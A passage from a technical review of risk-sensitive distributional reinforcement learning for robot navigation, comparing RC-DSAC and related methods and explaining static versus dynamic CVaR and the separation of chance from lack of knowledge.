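Resampling works because soft actor-critic is an off-policy method, so it can learn from experience that a different policy collected. The critic's target takes only the state, action, reward and next state from the buffer. The old β influenced which action the robot picked, but not how the world responded to it. A robot that enters a passage at 0.4 m/s is equally likely to hit something whether its setting was bold or cautious. The agent's behaviour from the next state onwards does depend on β, and the algorithm gets that from the current actor and the target critic at the new level. The argument also holds when a history of observations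 replaces the state, since the history includes the robot's earlier commands.

Resampling lets one crash train the networks at every risk level. It also trains the cautious policy on a wider range of situations. A cautious robot rarely enters a tight gap, so the stored variant has few examples of how to act there at a low β. The resampling variant also trains the cautious policy on gaps that bolder robots entered, which should help if a user lowers β when the robot is already inside one.

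The drawback is that the actor may propose a next action that no robot has tried in that state, and the target then depends on the critic's guess. This is less of a problem than it would be with data from one policy, because the buffer contains episodes from all risk levels. The buffer holds 5 million experiences, exactly enough for 5,000 training episodes of 1,000 decisions each, so it never has to discard early experiences.

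### Why the critic needs the risk level

Suppose the narrow passage and the detour from the earlier example both start at a junction at the end of a north road, and a south road always returns 5. We ignore discounting and step costs. At β = 0.25, the robot takes the detour because it scores 6 and the passage scores only 2. The north road therefore returns 6, which is better than the south road's 5. At β = 1, the robot drives through the passage, so the north road returns −10 on one trip in ten and 10 on the rest.

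Turning north thus has two different return distributions, depending on how cautious the robot will be later. A critic without β as an input can learn only one distribution for it. Methods with adjustable caution handle this in three ways, which give the north road different scores for a robot set to β = 0.25:

| Design | Later behaviour behind the critic's estimates | Score of the north road | Robot's choice |
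|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and critic both take β (RC-DSAC) | The same β from now on | 6 | North |
| Only the actor takes β | A mixture of the levels used in training | 2.8 | South |
| Risk-neutral network, with its quantiles reweighted when the agent acts | Risk-neutral from the next step on | 2 | South |

In the middle row, training draws β uniformly between 0 and 1. Half of the robots then take the detour and half the passage, so the north road returns −10 with probability 0.05, 6 with probability 0.5 and 10 otherwise. The worst quarter of those outcomes averages 2.8. In the two lower rows, the robot gives up one point of return to avoid a risk that it would never have taken.

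RC-DSAC's estimates also depend on β staying constant for the rest of the episode. If the user changes β partway through, the critic's earlier estimates were based on behavior the agent no longer follows.

#### Conditioning only the actor

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, gave β only to the actor of a four-legged robot. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, did the same for a wheeled robot with an arm. Both groups built on proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method that learns from fresh experience and makes limited changes to the policy at each update. Their critic predicts 200 quantiles (in Groom and colleagues' version) of the return from a state, without looking at the action. A distortion measure turns these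 quantiles into a value V_β(s), and the actor learns from errors of the form

r + γV_β(s′) − V_β(s)

If an action leads to a state with a higher risk-adjusted value than expected, the actor makes that action more likely at that β. PPO compares the new policy with the one that collected the data, so each experience has to keep its original β rather than a resampled one.

Groom and colleagues call their critic risk-neutral, which is accurate in that they train it without distortion. But the robots it learns from act at risk levels drawn from −1 to 1 on Wang's scale, so its quantiles describe returns from a mixture of cautious and bold behaviour, not from a risk-neutral robot. The critic may be able to infer part of the risk level from the robot's velocity and previous action, which it receives as inputs.

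The actual rewards that follow an action also reduce the error, because they come from a robot acting at its own β. PPO sums the temporal-difference errors of successive steps, giving later steps less weight. With Groom and colleagues' settings, the weight falls by about 6% per step, so the actual rewards count for roughly 17 steps, or a little over half a second. Hazards further ahead affect the update mainly through the mixed critic.

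The main attraction of this design is that it works with PPO, the usual choice for legged robots. In Schneider and colleagues' simulator, quantile DSAC reached an average return of 21.1 and did not learn to walk properly. Their method reached 27.6 with risk-neutral training, about the same as ordinary PPO at 27.9. They also report that the policy stayed stable at risk levels outside the training range, becoming more cautious or more daring.

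#### Reweighting a risk-neutral network

The simplest design trains an ordinary risk-neutral IQN agent with no risk input. After training, the agent scores each action by averaging only the lowest β share of its quantiles. The agent never follows this cautious policy during training, so it doesn't learn the policy's consequences.

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail badly. A simulated boat has to reach a goal among obstacles and whirlpools that its sonar cannot detect. The researchers tested each setting on three sets of 50 layouts.

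| β when acting | Success, 6 obstacles and 4 whirlpools | Success, 10 obstacles and 8 whirlpools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |

Nearly all the failures in the easier setting were collisions or exits from the test area rather than timeouts. So the settings meant to be safer made the boat crash far more often.

Zhang and colleagues blame the discarded quantiles, since CVaR at β = 0.25 discards three quarters of what the network has learned. The critic's assumption that the boat will drive normally from the next step onward may also contribute. If the boat instead acts cautiously at every step, that could explain why its successful trips in the easier setting took 83 seconds at β = 0.25, compared with 35 seconds at β = 1. The lowest quantiles may also be inaccurate, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

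The paper's own method, PAIQN, gives the quantiles random weights when the agent chooses actions during training. The weights become uniform as training goes on, so the final network is again approximately risk-neutral. In the easier setting, this raised success at β = 0.5 from 54.7% to 94.7%, but at β = 0.25 success fell to 8.7%. More varied experience evidently made moderate caution usable, but not strong caution.

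PAIQN got its best success rates, 97.3% in the easier setting and 86.7% in the harder one, with a different rule for acting. For each action, the rule finds the least favourable quantile weights within a small distance of uniform weights. With the setting Zhang and colleagues chose, it would raise the weight of a crash that has a 10% chance of happening to about 13%, as CVaR does at β = 0.76. Such mild caution departs little from what a risk-neutral network was trained for, because the cautious agent and the neutral one will mostly act alike. The gain over acting neutrally was also small, at 1.3 and 4 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not test RC-DSAC, so it is unclear how much the boat would have gained from a critic that takes the risk level as an input.

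### RC-DSAC in simulation

Choi and colleagues trained every agent for 5,000 episodes in 500 random office-like layouts, then tested it for 500 episodes in 50 new layouts from the same generator. An episode lasts a little over two minutes and continues after a collision, so an agent can crash several times. The narrow sensor covers about 86 degrees in front of the robot. The sparse sensor covers all directions, but with 18 readings instead of 180.

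The table shows mean collisions and mean total reward per episode. Quantile DSAC has two rows because Choi and colleagues trained a separate agent for each risk level.

| Agent (CVaR, except SAC) | β | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: reward | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, resampling | 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| | 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| | 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
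| | 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| RC-DSAC, stored | 0.25 | 0.68 | 444 | 0.37 | 495 |
| | 0.5 | 1.00 | 398 | 0.38 | 499 |
| | 0.75 | 1.10 | 431 | 0.39 | 501 |
| | 1 | 1.59 | 298 | 1.00 | 478 |
| Quantile DSAC | 0.25 | 1.05 | 432 | 0.76 | 417 |
| | 0.75 | 0.72 | 300 | 0.63 | 515 |
| SAC | none | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

Lowering β mostly reduces collisions, as it should. With resampling and the sparse sensor, they fall with each reduction in β, from 0.55 to 0.19. With the narrow sensor, the more cautious β = 0.25 gives slightly more collisions than β = 0.5. The difference of 0.08 is smaller than its standard error, about 0.1 given the variation between episodes, so it could easily be chance. But there is also no sign that lowering β below 0.5 made the robot with the narrow sensor any safer.

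Much of RC-DSAC's improvement over SAC is present even at β = 1, where the policy is risk-neutral. With resampling and the sparse sensor, collisions fall from 1.62 for SAC to 0.55 for RC-DSAC at β = 1, and lowering β to 0.25 removes another 0.36. About three quarters of the total reduction therefore occurs without risk aversion, and with the narrow sensor the share is still more than half. The cause might be the quantile critic or the variety of behaviour during training. Training quantile DSAC at β = 1 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Choi and colleagues did not do this. The stored variant has a much smaller advantage over SAC at β = 1 with the narrow sensor, and its reward there is the lowest in the table.

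How much reward the robot loses by being more cautious depends on its sensor. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 with resampling reduces the reward by 12% with the narrow sensor and 3% with the sparse one. With the sparse sensor, β = 0.5 leads to about half as many collisions as β = 1 and a slightly higher reward. A robot that can sense in all directions, even poorly, seems able to avoid obstacles without giving up much progress.

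The power-law agents did better still. With resampling, the agent at β = −1.5 had the fewest collisions of all, 0.48 with the narrow sensor and 0.17 with the sparse one. With the narrow sensor, it also collected a reward of 512, compared with 404 for CVaR at β = 0.25. Changing β had less effect than it did with CVaR, though. Collisions with the sparse sensor stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 for β between −0.5 and −2. This may be partly because these settings cover a narrower range of caution. For a 10% chance of a crash, they correspond to CVaR levels from about 0.68 to 0.37, whereas the CVaR tests went from 1 to 0.25.

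Choi and colleagues compared the training variants by averaging results over both risk measures, at the levels for which they had also trained separate quantile DSAC agents. Resampling averaged 0.64 collisions with the narrow sensor and 0.26 with the sparse one. The stored variant averaged 0.95 and 0.44, and the separately trained agents 0.91 and 0.68. Resampling also had the highest average reward with the narrow sensor, but the lowest by a few points with the sparse one. Overall, a single adjustable agent did about as well as or better than agents trained for one level.

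These averages come from very few training runs. Choi and colleagues describe one RC-DSAC agent per risk measure, so luck in training could account for some of the differences between algorithms. The quantile DSAC results suggest how large this effect might be, since with both sensors the agent trained at β = 0.25 had more collisions than the one trained at β = 0.75. Comparisons between risk levels of one RC-DSAC agent are more reliable because all levels share the same weights.

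NAVER LABS called the collision rates "disappointing" and attributed them partly to the simulated low-cost sensors. Even the best agent crashed about once every six episodes. The laboratory also said it would be natural to compare the agents on the risk-averse objectives they were trained for. It published only mean collisions and mean reward, so readers cannot tell whether the agent at β = 0.25 had the best average over the worst quarter of episodes.

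### RC-DSAC on a real robot

Choi and colleagues also put the agents on a wheeled robot with four depth cameras and sent it along a 53.7 m course through a cluttered office. Each agent made one run in each direction.

| Agent | Setting | Collisions, both runs | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 0 | 221 s |
| RC-DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.75 | 1 | 221 s |
| RC-DSAC | Power law, β = −2 | 0 | 226 s |
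| RC-DSAC | Power law, β = −1 | 1 | 214 s |
| Quantile DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.25 | 0 | 269 s |
| Quantile DSAC | CVaR, β = 0.75 | 0 | 218 s |
| Quantile DSAC | Power law, β = −2 | 0 | 213 s |
| Quantile DSAC | Power law, β = −1 | 0 | 215 s |
| SAC | none | 5 | 226 s |

SAC had five collisions, fairly clearly more than the other agents. However, the test gives almost no evidence about the effect of β. For each risk measure, RC-DSAC had one collision at the less cautious setting and none at the more cautious one, which could well be luck with only two runs per setting. The two CVaR settings took the same total time. Quantile DSAC had no collisions, but the agent trained at β = 0.25 was slow because, according to NAVER LABS, it wavered from side to side whenever it came near an obstacle.

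### Conditioning on a reward weight

A policy can also take a reward weight as its input. Choi and colleagues trained their penalty-conditioned agent this way, with weights between 0.1 and 2 on the collision penalty. For any one weight the task is ordinary risk-neutral reinforcement learning, so the critic only has to estimate the mean return, not the full return distribution.

The weight gave the user less control than β did. With the narrow sensor, doubling the penalty had hardly any effect, and a penalty of 15 brought no clear improvement either, with 1.50 collisions. With the sparse sensor, doubling the penalty removed about a third of the collisions, while RC-DSAC with resampling removed about two thirds over its range of β. The training range ended at a weight of 2, so the results don't show what a much larger penalty would have done.

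Schneider and colleagues built two methods of this kind to compare with their own on a walking robot. One scales the reward for following the commanded speed by a factor between 0 and 2, so low values should make the robot prioritize staying upright over following the command. Schneider and colleagues note that it is often hard to predict how a reward term will affect the learned behaviour, and that the terms interact. For example, a high penalty on motor torque can keep the robot from discovering the reward for moving at the right speed. The other method treats the separate reward terms as if they were outcomes of a lottery and applies Wang's measure to them. This avoids choosing a term by hand, but they could train it only over a sixth of the range of levels that they used for their own method. Both methods apply the risk preference to the reward before the environment's randomness comes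 into play, so the preference cannot account for how uncertain an action's outcome is.

A policy can also take the limit in a safety constraint as input. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy that adapts to a new limit without retraining. A user who wants to cap the rate of some unsafe event may find this limit more natural to set than β.

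### More than one kind of risk measure

RC-DSAC's single number sets the risk level within only one family of measures, so Choi and colleagues had to train one agent for CVaR and another for the power law. A user who wants to change the type of measure rather than just its level would still have to retrain.

This limitation disappears with a Gaussian critic, as in Multi-style DSAC, which builds on the Gaussian DSAC of Duan and colleagues. For a normal distribution, every distortion measure, including CVaR, is the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. CVaR at β = 0.5, for instance, is the mean minus 0.80 standard deviations, and so is Wang's measure at β = −0.80. A single input, the multiple, therefore covers all of them, but only because a Gaussian critic can't represent the differences in the tails that would make the choice of measure matter. Schneider and colleagues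 name an earlier policy with a Gaussian critic and an adjustable CVaR level as the work closest to their own.

*Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) introduced GRIPS, a method that accepts any risk measure that is a weighted average of return quantiles, including CVaR, Wang's measure, the median and risk-seeking measures. The user supplies points on the measure's distortion function. A separate network, trained beforehand on random increasing curves, compresses these points into a short list of numbers, which the actor and critic receive in place of β.

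During training, GRIPS draws a random list for each episode. Like RC-DSAC with resampling, it then replaces that list with a new one for the updates. Very optimistic measures can destabilize training, so Yoo and colleagues limit the average value of the distortion function. This average is 0.5 for a risk-neutral measure and β/2 for CVaR.

The compressing network must produce curves that rise from left to right, since otherwise they would mix up bad and good outcomes. Yoo and colleagues guarantee this with a network that can only represent increasing functions, and they use the same kind of network for the critic so that its quantiles never cross. They tested how much this constraint matters on a one-step task in which the best action is −1 for the worst case, 0 for CVaR at β = 0.5 and 1 for the mean. The agent's errors were smaller for all three measures with the constraint, and without it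 the agent did reasonably well only for the mean.

The comparison agents were IQN-style agents with an actor, each trained for one risk measure. In a simulated driving task, GRIPS scored 16% to 54% higher than these specialists. In a trading task with moderate volatility, it scored 4% to 54% higher. In a more volatile trading task, its scores ranged from 7% lower to 47% higher, excluding one measure for which the specialist's score was an outlier. GRIPS's higher scores are surprising because it never trained for a particular measure, while each specialist trained only for the measure it was tested on.

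Yoo and colleagues think the explanation is exploration, because random risk measures lead the agent to try many kinds of behaviour. To check this, they added noise to the rewards of three simulated walking tasks. By their estimate, HalfCheetah needs the least exploration and Walker2d the most. GRIPS and RC-DSAC both did about 24% worse than the specialists in HalfCheetah and about 53% better in Walker2d. An agent trained at many risk levels can use what it learned at bolder settings when it acts cautiously. This could also explain why RC-DSAC at β = 0.25 had fewer collisions than the quantile DSAC agent trained only for that level, and why the ant that Ma and colleagues trained at β = 0.1 never became competent.

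A good risk score did not always mean fewer crashes in these tests. In the driving task, where the reward measures how well the car keeps to its route, RC-DSAC and the specialists had similar scores for the same risk measure but very different collision rates. GRIPS also excludes some risk measures, such as variance, because they are not weighted averages of quantiles.

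## What a risk level means over a sequence of decisions

RC-DSAC applies β at every decision, to the return from that moment on. A user who sets β = 0.1 would naturally expect the agent to make its worst 10% of episodes as good as possible, which is a different objective. The two objectives can favour different actions whenever chance affects what happens before the agent's last decision.

### Static and dynamic risk

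Static risk applies a risk measure once, to the return of the whole episode. Static CVaR at β = 0.1 is therefore the average return over the worst 10% of episodes, which is what the user had in mind. Dynamic risk, or nested risk, measures risk afresh at each step. Its score for an action is

D(s, a) = CVaR_β[r + γD(s′, a′)]

so each step takes the CVaR of the next step's CVaR, and the distribution of whole returns never enters the calculation.

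Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call an agent time-consistent if it later makes the choices it planned. An agent that maximizes the mean is always time-consistent, but one that maximizes the CVaR of its remaining return with the same β at every decision may not be.

Suppose an episode returns 20 with probability one half. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a certain 4 and an even gamble on 0 or 12. At the start of the episode, with β = 0.5, the agent considers only the worst half of all outcomes, which is the branch with the choice. That half averages 4 if the agent plans to take the certain return and 6 if it plans to gamble, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent applies β = 0.5 again when it reaches the choice, it considers only the worse half of the gamble, which is 0, and so takes the certain 4.

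| β | Static CVaR if the agent takes the 4 | Static CVaR if it gambles | Best static plan | Choice when the agent reapplies β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | Take the 4 | Take the 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Gamble | Take the 4 |
| 0.7 | 8.6 | 10 | Gamble | Take the 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 13 | Gamble | Gamble |

The agent that reapplies β misses the best static plan at every level between 0.375 and 0.75.

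To follow the best plan, the agent would have to change its risk level during the episode. If the initial level is β = 0.5, the branch with the choice makes up the entire worst half of episodes, so all its outcomes count equally and the agent should act there as if β were 1. If the initial level is β = 0.25, the worst quarter of episodes is half of that branch, so the level at the choice should be 0.5. Gagne and Dayan give a similar example in which the level has to rise from 0.1 to 1 after an unlucky transition.

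### Reapplying the same level

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that an agent that reapplies β does not, in general, find the best plan for either static or dynamic risk. Their proof uses symbols, but β = 0.2 and the following numbers meet its conditions. A gamble has two stages, each with a 0.3 chance of bad luck. It returns 0 if the agent is unlucky twice and 1 otherwise. The agent can instead take a certain 0.01.

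If the agent has to choose at the start, the gamble returns 0 with probability 0.09, so its worst fifth averages 0.55. An agent with an accurate quantile critic takes the gamble. Dynamic risk scores the gamble 0, because the worst fifth of the second stage is always 0, and reaching that stage then counts as a certain 0 when the first stage is evaluated. The best policy for dynamic risk therefore takes the 0.01.

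If the agent chooses only after the first piece of bad luck, it compares 0.01 with a gamble that fails with probability 0.3. The worst fifth of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so an agent that reapplies β takes the 0.01. Its static CVaR over whole episodes is then 0.01, whereas always gambling would give 0.55. Always gambling is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on earlier rewards, so remembering them would not correct this mistake.

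The loss can be much larger. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task with two rounds and β = 0.1. In each round the agent either accepts a certain loss of 5 or takes a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. An agent that gambles twice loses overall in only one episode out of a hundred, and its worst tenth of episodes averages 79. (The paper's table has 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1.) But an agent that reapplies β in the second round accepts the certain loss, because the worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is −10. In the first round it can then expect −15 in the worst tenth if it gambles and −10 if it doesn't, so it accepts the certain loss there too and ends every episode with −10.

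Zhou and colleagues also prove that, for every distortion measure except the mean, repeated updates of this kind may not converge to the best static score. The critic in their own algorithm learns the return of the whole episode, including past rewards, for each possible history.

### Changing the level along the way

An obvious fix is to update the level after each step and give the running level to the policy as an input. Chow and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does this in 2015, and many later methods adopted the approach. It treats CVaR at level β as the mean outcome when an adversary changes the probabilities to make that mean as unfavourable as possible, multiplying the probability of any outcome by at most 1/β. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state by ξ, the running level in that state becomes βξ. In the two-stage example at β = 0.5, the adversary doubles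 the probability of the branch with the choice, so the level there rises to 1.

This calculation gives the exact CVaR of a policy that ignores the running level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when a program uses it to search for the best policy, however finely the program divides the range of levels. In their counterexample, half of all episodes return 10. In the other half, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At β = 0.5, the static CVaR is 0 if the agent takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles. No policy can therefore score above 0, but the algorithm computes an optimum of 4.

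The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has fixed the probabilities. If the adversary puts all the weight on the branch with the choice, the agent gambles, for a mean of 40. If the adversary puts less than 0.6 there, the agent takes the 0. The adversary does best with a weight of 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real agent has to choose its action first, and which episodes make up the worst half then depends on that action.

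Hau and colleagues list several published methods that inherited the mistake and note that it also affects work on motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar decomposition works for value at risk because its formula contains a maximum where CVaR's has a minimum, so the order of optimization makes no difference. However, value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) traced the error to policies whose actions depend on the running level. They proved that the algorithm's score for such a policy is never below the policy's true static CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

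### Whether one policy can serve every level

Godbout and Durand proved that a single policy cannot, in general, be optimal for every initial β, a possibility that had been much of the running level's appeal. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a deterministic policy that receives only the current state and the running level.

The proof uses a three-action version of Hau and colleagues' example. The best action is different for initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the running level is 0.5 in all three cases when the agent reaches the choice. A deterministic policy that receives only the running level has to take the same action each time, so it is wrong for at least two of the three users.

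One such task is enough to prove the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show how often the conflict arises. It also assumes that the policy doesn't receive the initial β. A policy that does receive it, as RC-DSAC's actor does, can take a different action for each user. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent with an adjustable risk level. RC-DSAC still misses the best static plan, but this is because it reapplies β. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level, which goes beyond what their theorem shows. Methods that keep track of rewards can avoid the conflict without separate training.

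### Keeping track of the reward so far

Bäuerle and Ott published a correct method for static CVaR in 2011. It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, the maximum over b of b + E[min(Z − b, 0)]/β. For a fixed target b, the agent only has to minimize the average amount by which its return falls short of b. The method adds the remaining target to the state, which makes this an ordinary problem of minimizing a mean. After a reward r, the remaining target changes from b to (b − r)/γ.

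In the two-stage example, an agent with a target of 12 falls short by 8 if it takes the 4 and by 6 on average if it gambles, so it gambles. With a target of 4, taking the 4 never falls short, while gambling falls short by 2 on average, so the agent takes the 4. The target of 12 gives the best static plan for β = 0.5, and the target of 4 gives the best static plan for β = 0.25.

The remaining target also determines how the agent's caution changes during an episode. If all possible outcomes fall short of the target, every point counts equally and the agent is risk-neutral. If the agent has already passed the target by a wide margin, it can take risks without falling short. It is cautious when the target lies between the good and bad outcomes.

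The remaining difficulty is finding the right target for a given β. One procedure alternates between finding the best policy for the current target and resetting the target to the β-quantile of that policy's return, but it can get stuck. In the example at β = 0.5, an agent that starts out planning to take the 4 has a 0.5-quantile of 4. With a target of 4, taking the 4 is the best policy, so the target stays at 4 and the agent never discovers the gamble. Trying several starting targets would avoid the problem here.

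#### Distributional versions

Lim and Malik combined this idea with a quantile critic. Their agent tracks the remaining target as it acts, but its critic learns a single return distribution for each state and action. That is enough only if the best static plan doesn't depend on earlier rewards. Otherwise, the right distribution varies with the remaining target. Lim and Malik left open whether their updates always converge.

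A more general method is to learn a separate return distribution for every combination of state and reward so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) develop the theory in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Dynamic programming works out the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. The distributional version stores return distributions in place of values. Alongside the state, Ávila Pires and colleagues track the agent's stock, which is the discounted reward so far plus an initial amount that the user can choose, with the sum rescaled to the current time step. They prove that a policy which depends only on the state and the stock can be optimal for many objectives that depend on the whole return distribution, including static CVaR if the initial stock is chosen correctly.

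They also built a deep learning agent on this principle and trained it on the Atari game Pong. They could make a single trained agent finish with various specific scores by changing the initial stock. Like β, the initial stock can be adjusted after training, but it sets a desired return instead of a degree of caution.

Moghimi and Ku extend static optimization to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, such as a blend of CVaR and the mean. Each level has its own quantile, so a single target is no longer enough. Their algorithm, QR-SRM, instead uses a concave function that bends at each quantile, and the agent maximizes the mean of this function applied to its total return. The state includes the reward so far and the current discount factor. Training alternates between improving the policy and updating the function. Moghimi and Ku prove that the score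 never falls from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee that it reaches the best possible value. After training, they use the running levels only to describe how the finished policy's risk preference changes during an episode. Hau and colleagues' objection does not apply to that use because it involves no search for a policy.

#### The 2026 Bellman operator

Bäuerle and Ott's method is hard to combine with reinforcement learning because the agent's only reward comes at the end of the episode and depends on the final shortfall. In addition, the usual convergence guarantee holds only if the critic's initial estimate belongs to a narrow class of functions. If the critic is limited to bounded functions, the equation's only solution is zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions.

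Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve both problems by paying the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. With the remaining target written as b, the new reward is

max(b, 0) − max(b − r, 0)

With a target of 12, a reward of 4 reduces the shortfall from 12 to 8, so the agent gets 4. A reward of 20 reduces the shortfall to 0, so the agent gets only 12. When rewards are counted this way, each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ, for any bounded first guess.

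The method also solves the task for every initial target at once, and this makes the risk level adjustable. Let V(b) be the largest average reduction in the shortfall that the agent can achieve from a target b. For positive targets, the static CVaR at level β is the maximum over b of

b + [V(b) − b]/β

In the two-stage example, V(4) = 4 and V(12) = 9. At β = 0.5, target 4 scores 4 and target 12 scores 6, so the user should pick 12, and the agent will gamble. At β = 0.25, target 4 still scores 4 but target 12 scores 0, so the user should pick 4, and the agent will take the certain return. Both answers come from the same learned function without retraining, and the conflict that Godbout and Durand found does not arise.

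Muni and colleagues prove bounds on the error from dividing the targets into a finite grid and give versions of value iteration and Q-learning that use such a grid. They have not built an actor-critic for continuous actions. Such an actor would need the remaining target as an input and an accurate record of the rewards received.

### The case for dynamic risk

Dynamic risk does not need this bookkeeping. It is time-consistent, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and repeated updates converge to that policy's score. But the score is hard to interpret, as Lim and Malik and *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) both point out. For example, a dynamic CVaR at β = 0.1 is not the average return of any fixed share of episodes.

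Rigter notes that dynamic risk compounds the risk of poor outcomes at every step. At β = 0.5, ten unlucky steps in a row, each with probability one half, can determine the whole score, although this happens in only about one episode in a thousand. In an example by Gagne and Dayan with β = 0.1, the agent accepts a guaranteed loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 with a probability of at most 0.001.

Dynamic risk can also be too optimistic. Suppose a quarter of episodes return 0 immediately, and the rest return 0 with probability one third and 12 otherwise. Half of all episodes then return 0, so the static CVaR at β = 0.5 is 0. The dynamic calculation first replaces the later gamble with its own CVaR, which is 4. The worst half of first-step outcomes is then equal parts 0 and 4, so the dynamic CVaR is 2.

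Gagne and Dayan compared static CVaR, dynamic CVaR and reapplied CVaR in a small grid world. The agent starts in the top row and gets 3 if it leaves on the right and −2 if it leaves on the left. Any move may make it slip down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. Falling off the bottom costs 15. These are the optimal policies at β = 0.18:

| Objective | In the top row | After slipping down |
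|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, judged from the start | Heads for the goal | Still heads for the goal, even along the edge |
| Same β reapplied to the remaining return | Heads for the goal | Turns back and gives up |
| Dynamic CVaR | Gives up at once | Gives up |

All three objectives equal the mean at β = 1 and approach the same worst case as β goes to 0. They differ at the settings in between, which a user of an adjustable agent is most likely to want.

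Static CVaR is the easiest objective to explain, but its behaviour in the bottom row is a serious drawback for a robot near people. After bad luck, the episode is already among the worst, so the static agent has less reason to be careful. A pedestrian would probably want the robot to be as careful after a collision as before it. Reapplying β keeps the agent's attitude to the future the same whatever has already happened, but the agent makes plans that it later abandons. For a financial portfolio, where only the final total matters, static CVaR is the more natural choice.

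### What RC-DSAC optimizes in practice

RC-DSAC reapplies β at every decision, so its objective is neither static nor dynamic CVaR. Its critic learns the full distribution of remaining returns, so the score doesn't compound from step to step as dynamic risk does. But in the two-stage example at β = 0.5, RC-DSAC would take the 4 and miss the plan that is best under static CVaR.

Choi and colleagues' actor receives the robot's history, so it could in principle respond to earlier bad luck. But its objective gives it no reason to do so for the sake of the episode's total, because the rewards already received would change every action's score equally. The static objective does depend on those rewards.

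With β = 0.1, the robot thus prefers, in each state, the action with the best average over its worst 10% of future outcomes, assuming the robot will keep choosing in the same way. Even at the first decision, this score does not describe the worst 10% of whole episodes, because it uses soft returns and discounting gives almost no weight to events more than a minute ahead.

Quantile DSAC also reapplies its risk measure at every decision, as do agents that reweight the quantiles of a risk-neutral network.

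Schneider and colleagues and Groom and colleagues train their robots with PPO, using a slightly different objective in which the actor learns partly from actual rewards. Training averages these rewards over many trials, so the actor is risk-neutral about chance in the immediate rewards, and β mainly changes the weight of later hazards. If the gamble in the two-stage example gave its reward on the next step and ended the episode, such an actor would learn to prefer it to the certain 4 at every β.

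## Separating chance from lack of knowledge

Papers on distributional reinforcement learning often treat the spread of a critic's return distribution as aleatoric uncertainty, the part that comes from chance. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) is one example. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the spread does reflect only chance, because the critic outputs the true probability of every return. A critic trained on little data also outputs a single distribution, but nothing in that distribution shows how far to trust it.

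Suppose the robot has made only three trips through the narrow passage, all without a crash. If the crash probability is 0.1, this happens 73% of the time. A critic that fits the three trips perfectly outputs 10 for every quantile, so CVaR is 10 at every β, and the robot chooses the passage however cautious its setting. If one of the three trips had ended in a crash, the critic would output the same quantiles as after 3,000 trips with 1,000 crashes.

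Accounting for the lack of data changes the comparison. If every crash rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule, the chance of a crash after three safe trips is 20% on the fourth. The passage's mean return is then 6, no better than the detour's.

Applying a risk level to a single quantile critic therefore makes the agent averse to chance as the critic estimates it, but not to the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, also conclude that distributional reinforcement learning on its own does not separate chance from lack of knowledge.

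In states unlike any in the training data, the spread of the predicted returns is not even a good estimate of chance, because the network is extrapolating. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) shows how arbitrary the spread can be. In one experiment, agents received no reward and always picked the action whose predicted return distribution had the largest variance, or the largest value of a higher moment. These agents would have explored widely if a wide spread reliably indicated unfamiliarity, but how far they explored depended strongly on whether the critic was of the QR-DQN or C51 type.

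### Splitting the variance

The usual remedy is to train several networks on the same task and compare them. Where data are plentiful, the networks should give similar answers, and where data are scarce, their answers should differ. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a decomposition. Let yᵢ(θ) be the value that network θ gives for quantile i. Then

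epistemic = the average over i of Var_θ[yᵢ(θ)]

aleatoric = the variance over i of E_θ[yᵢ(θ)]

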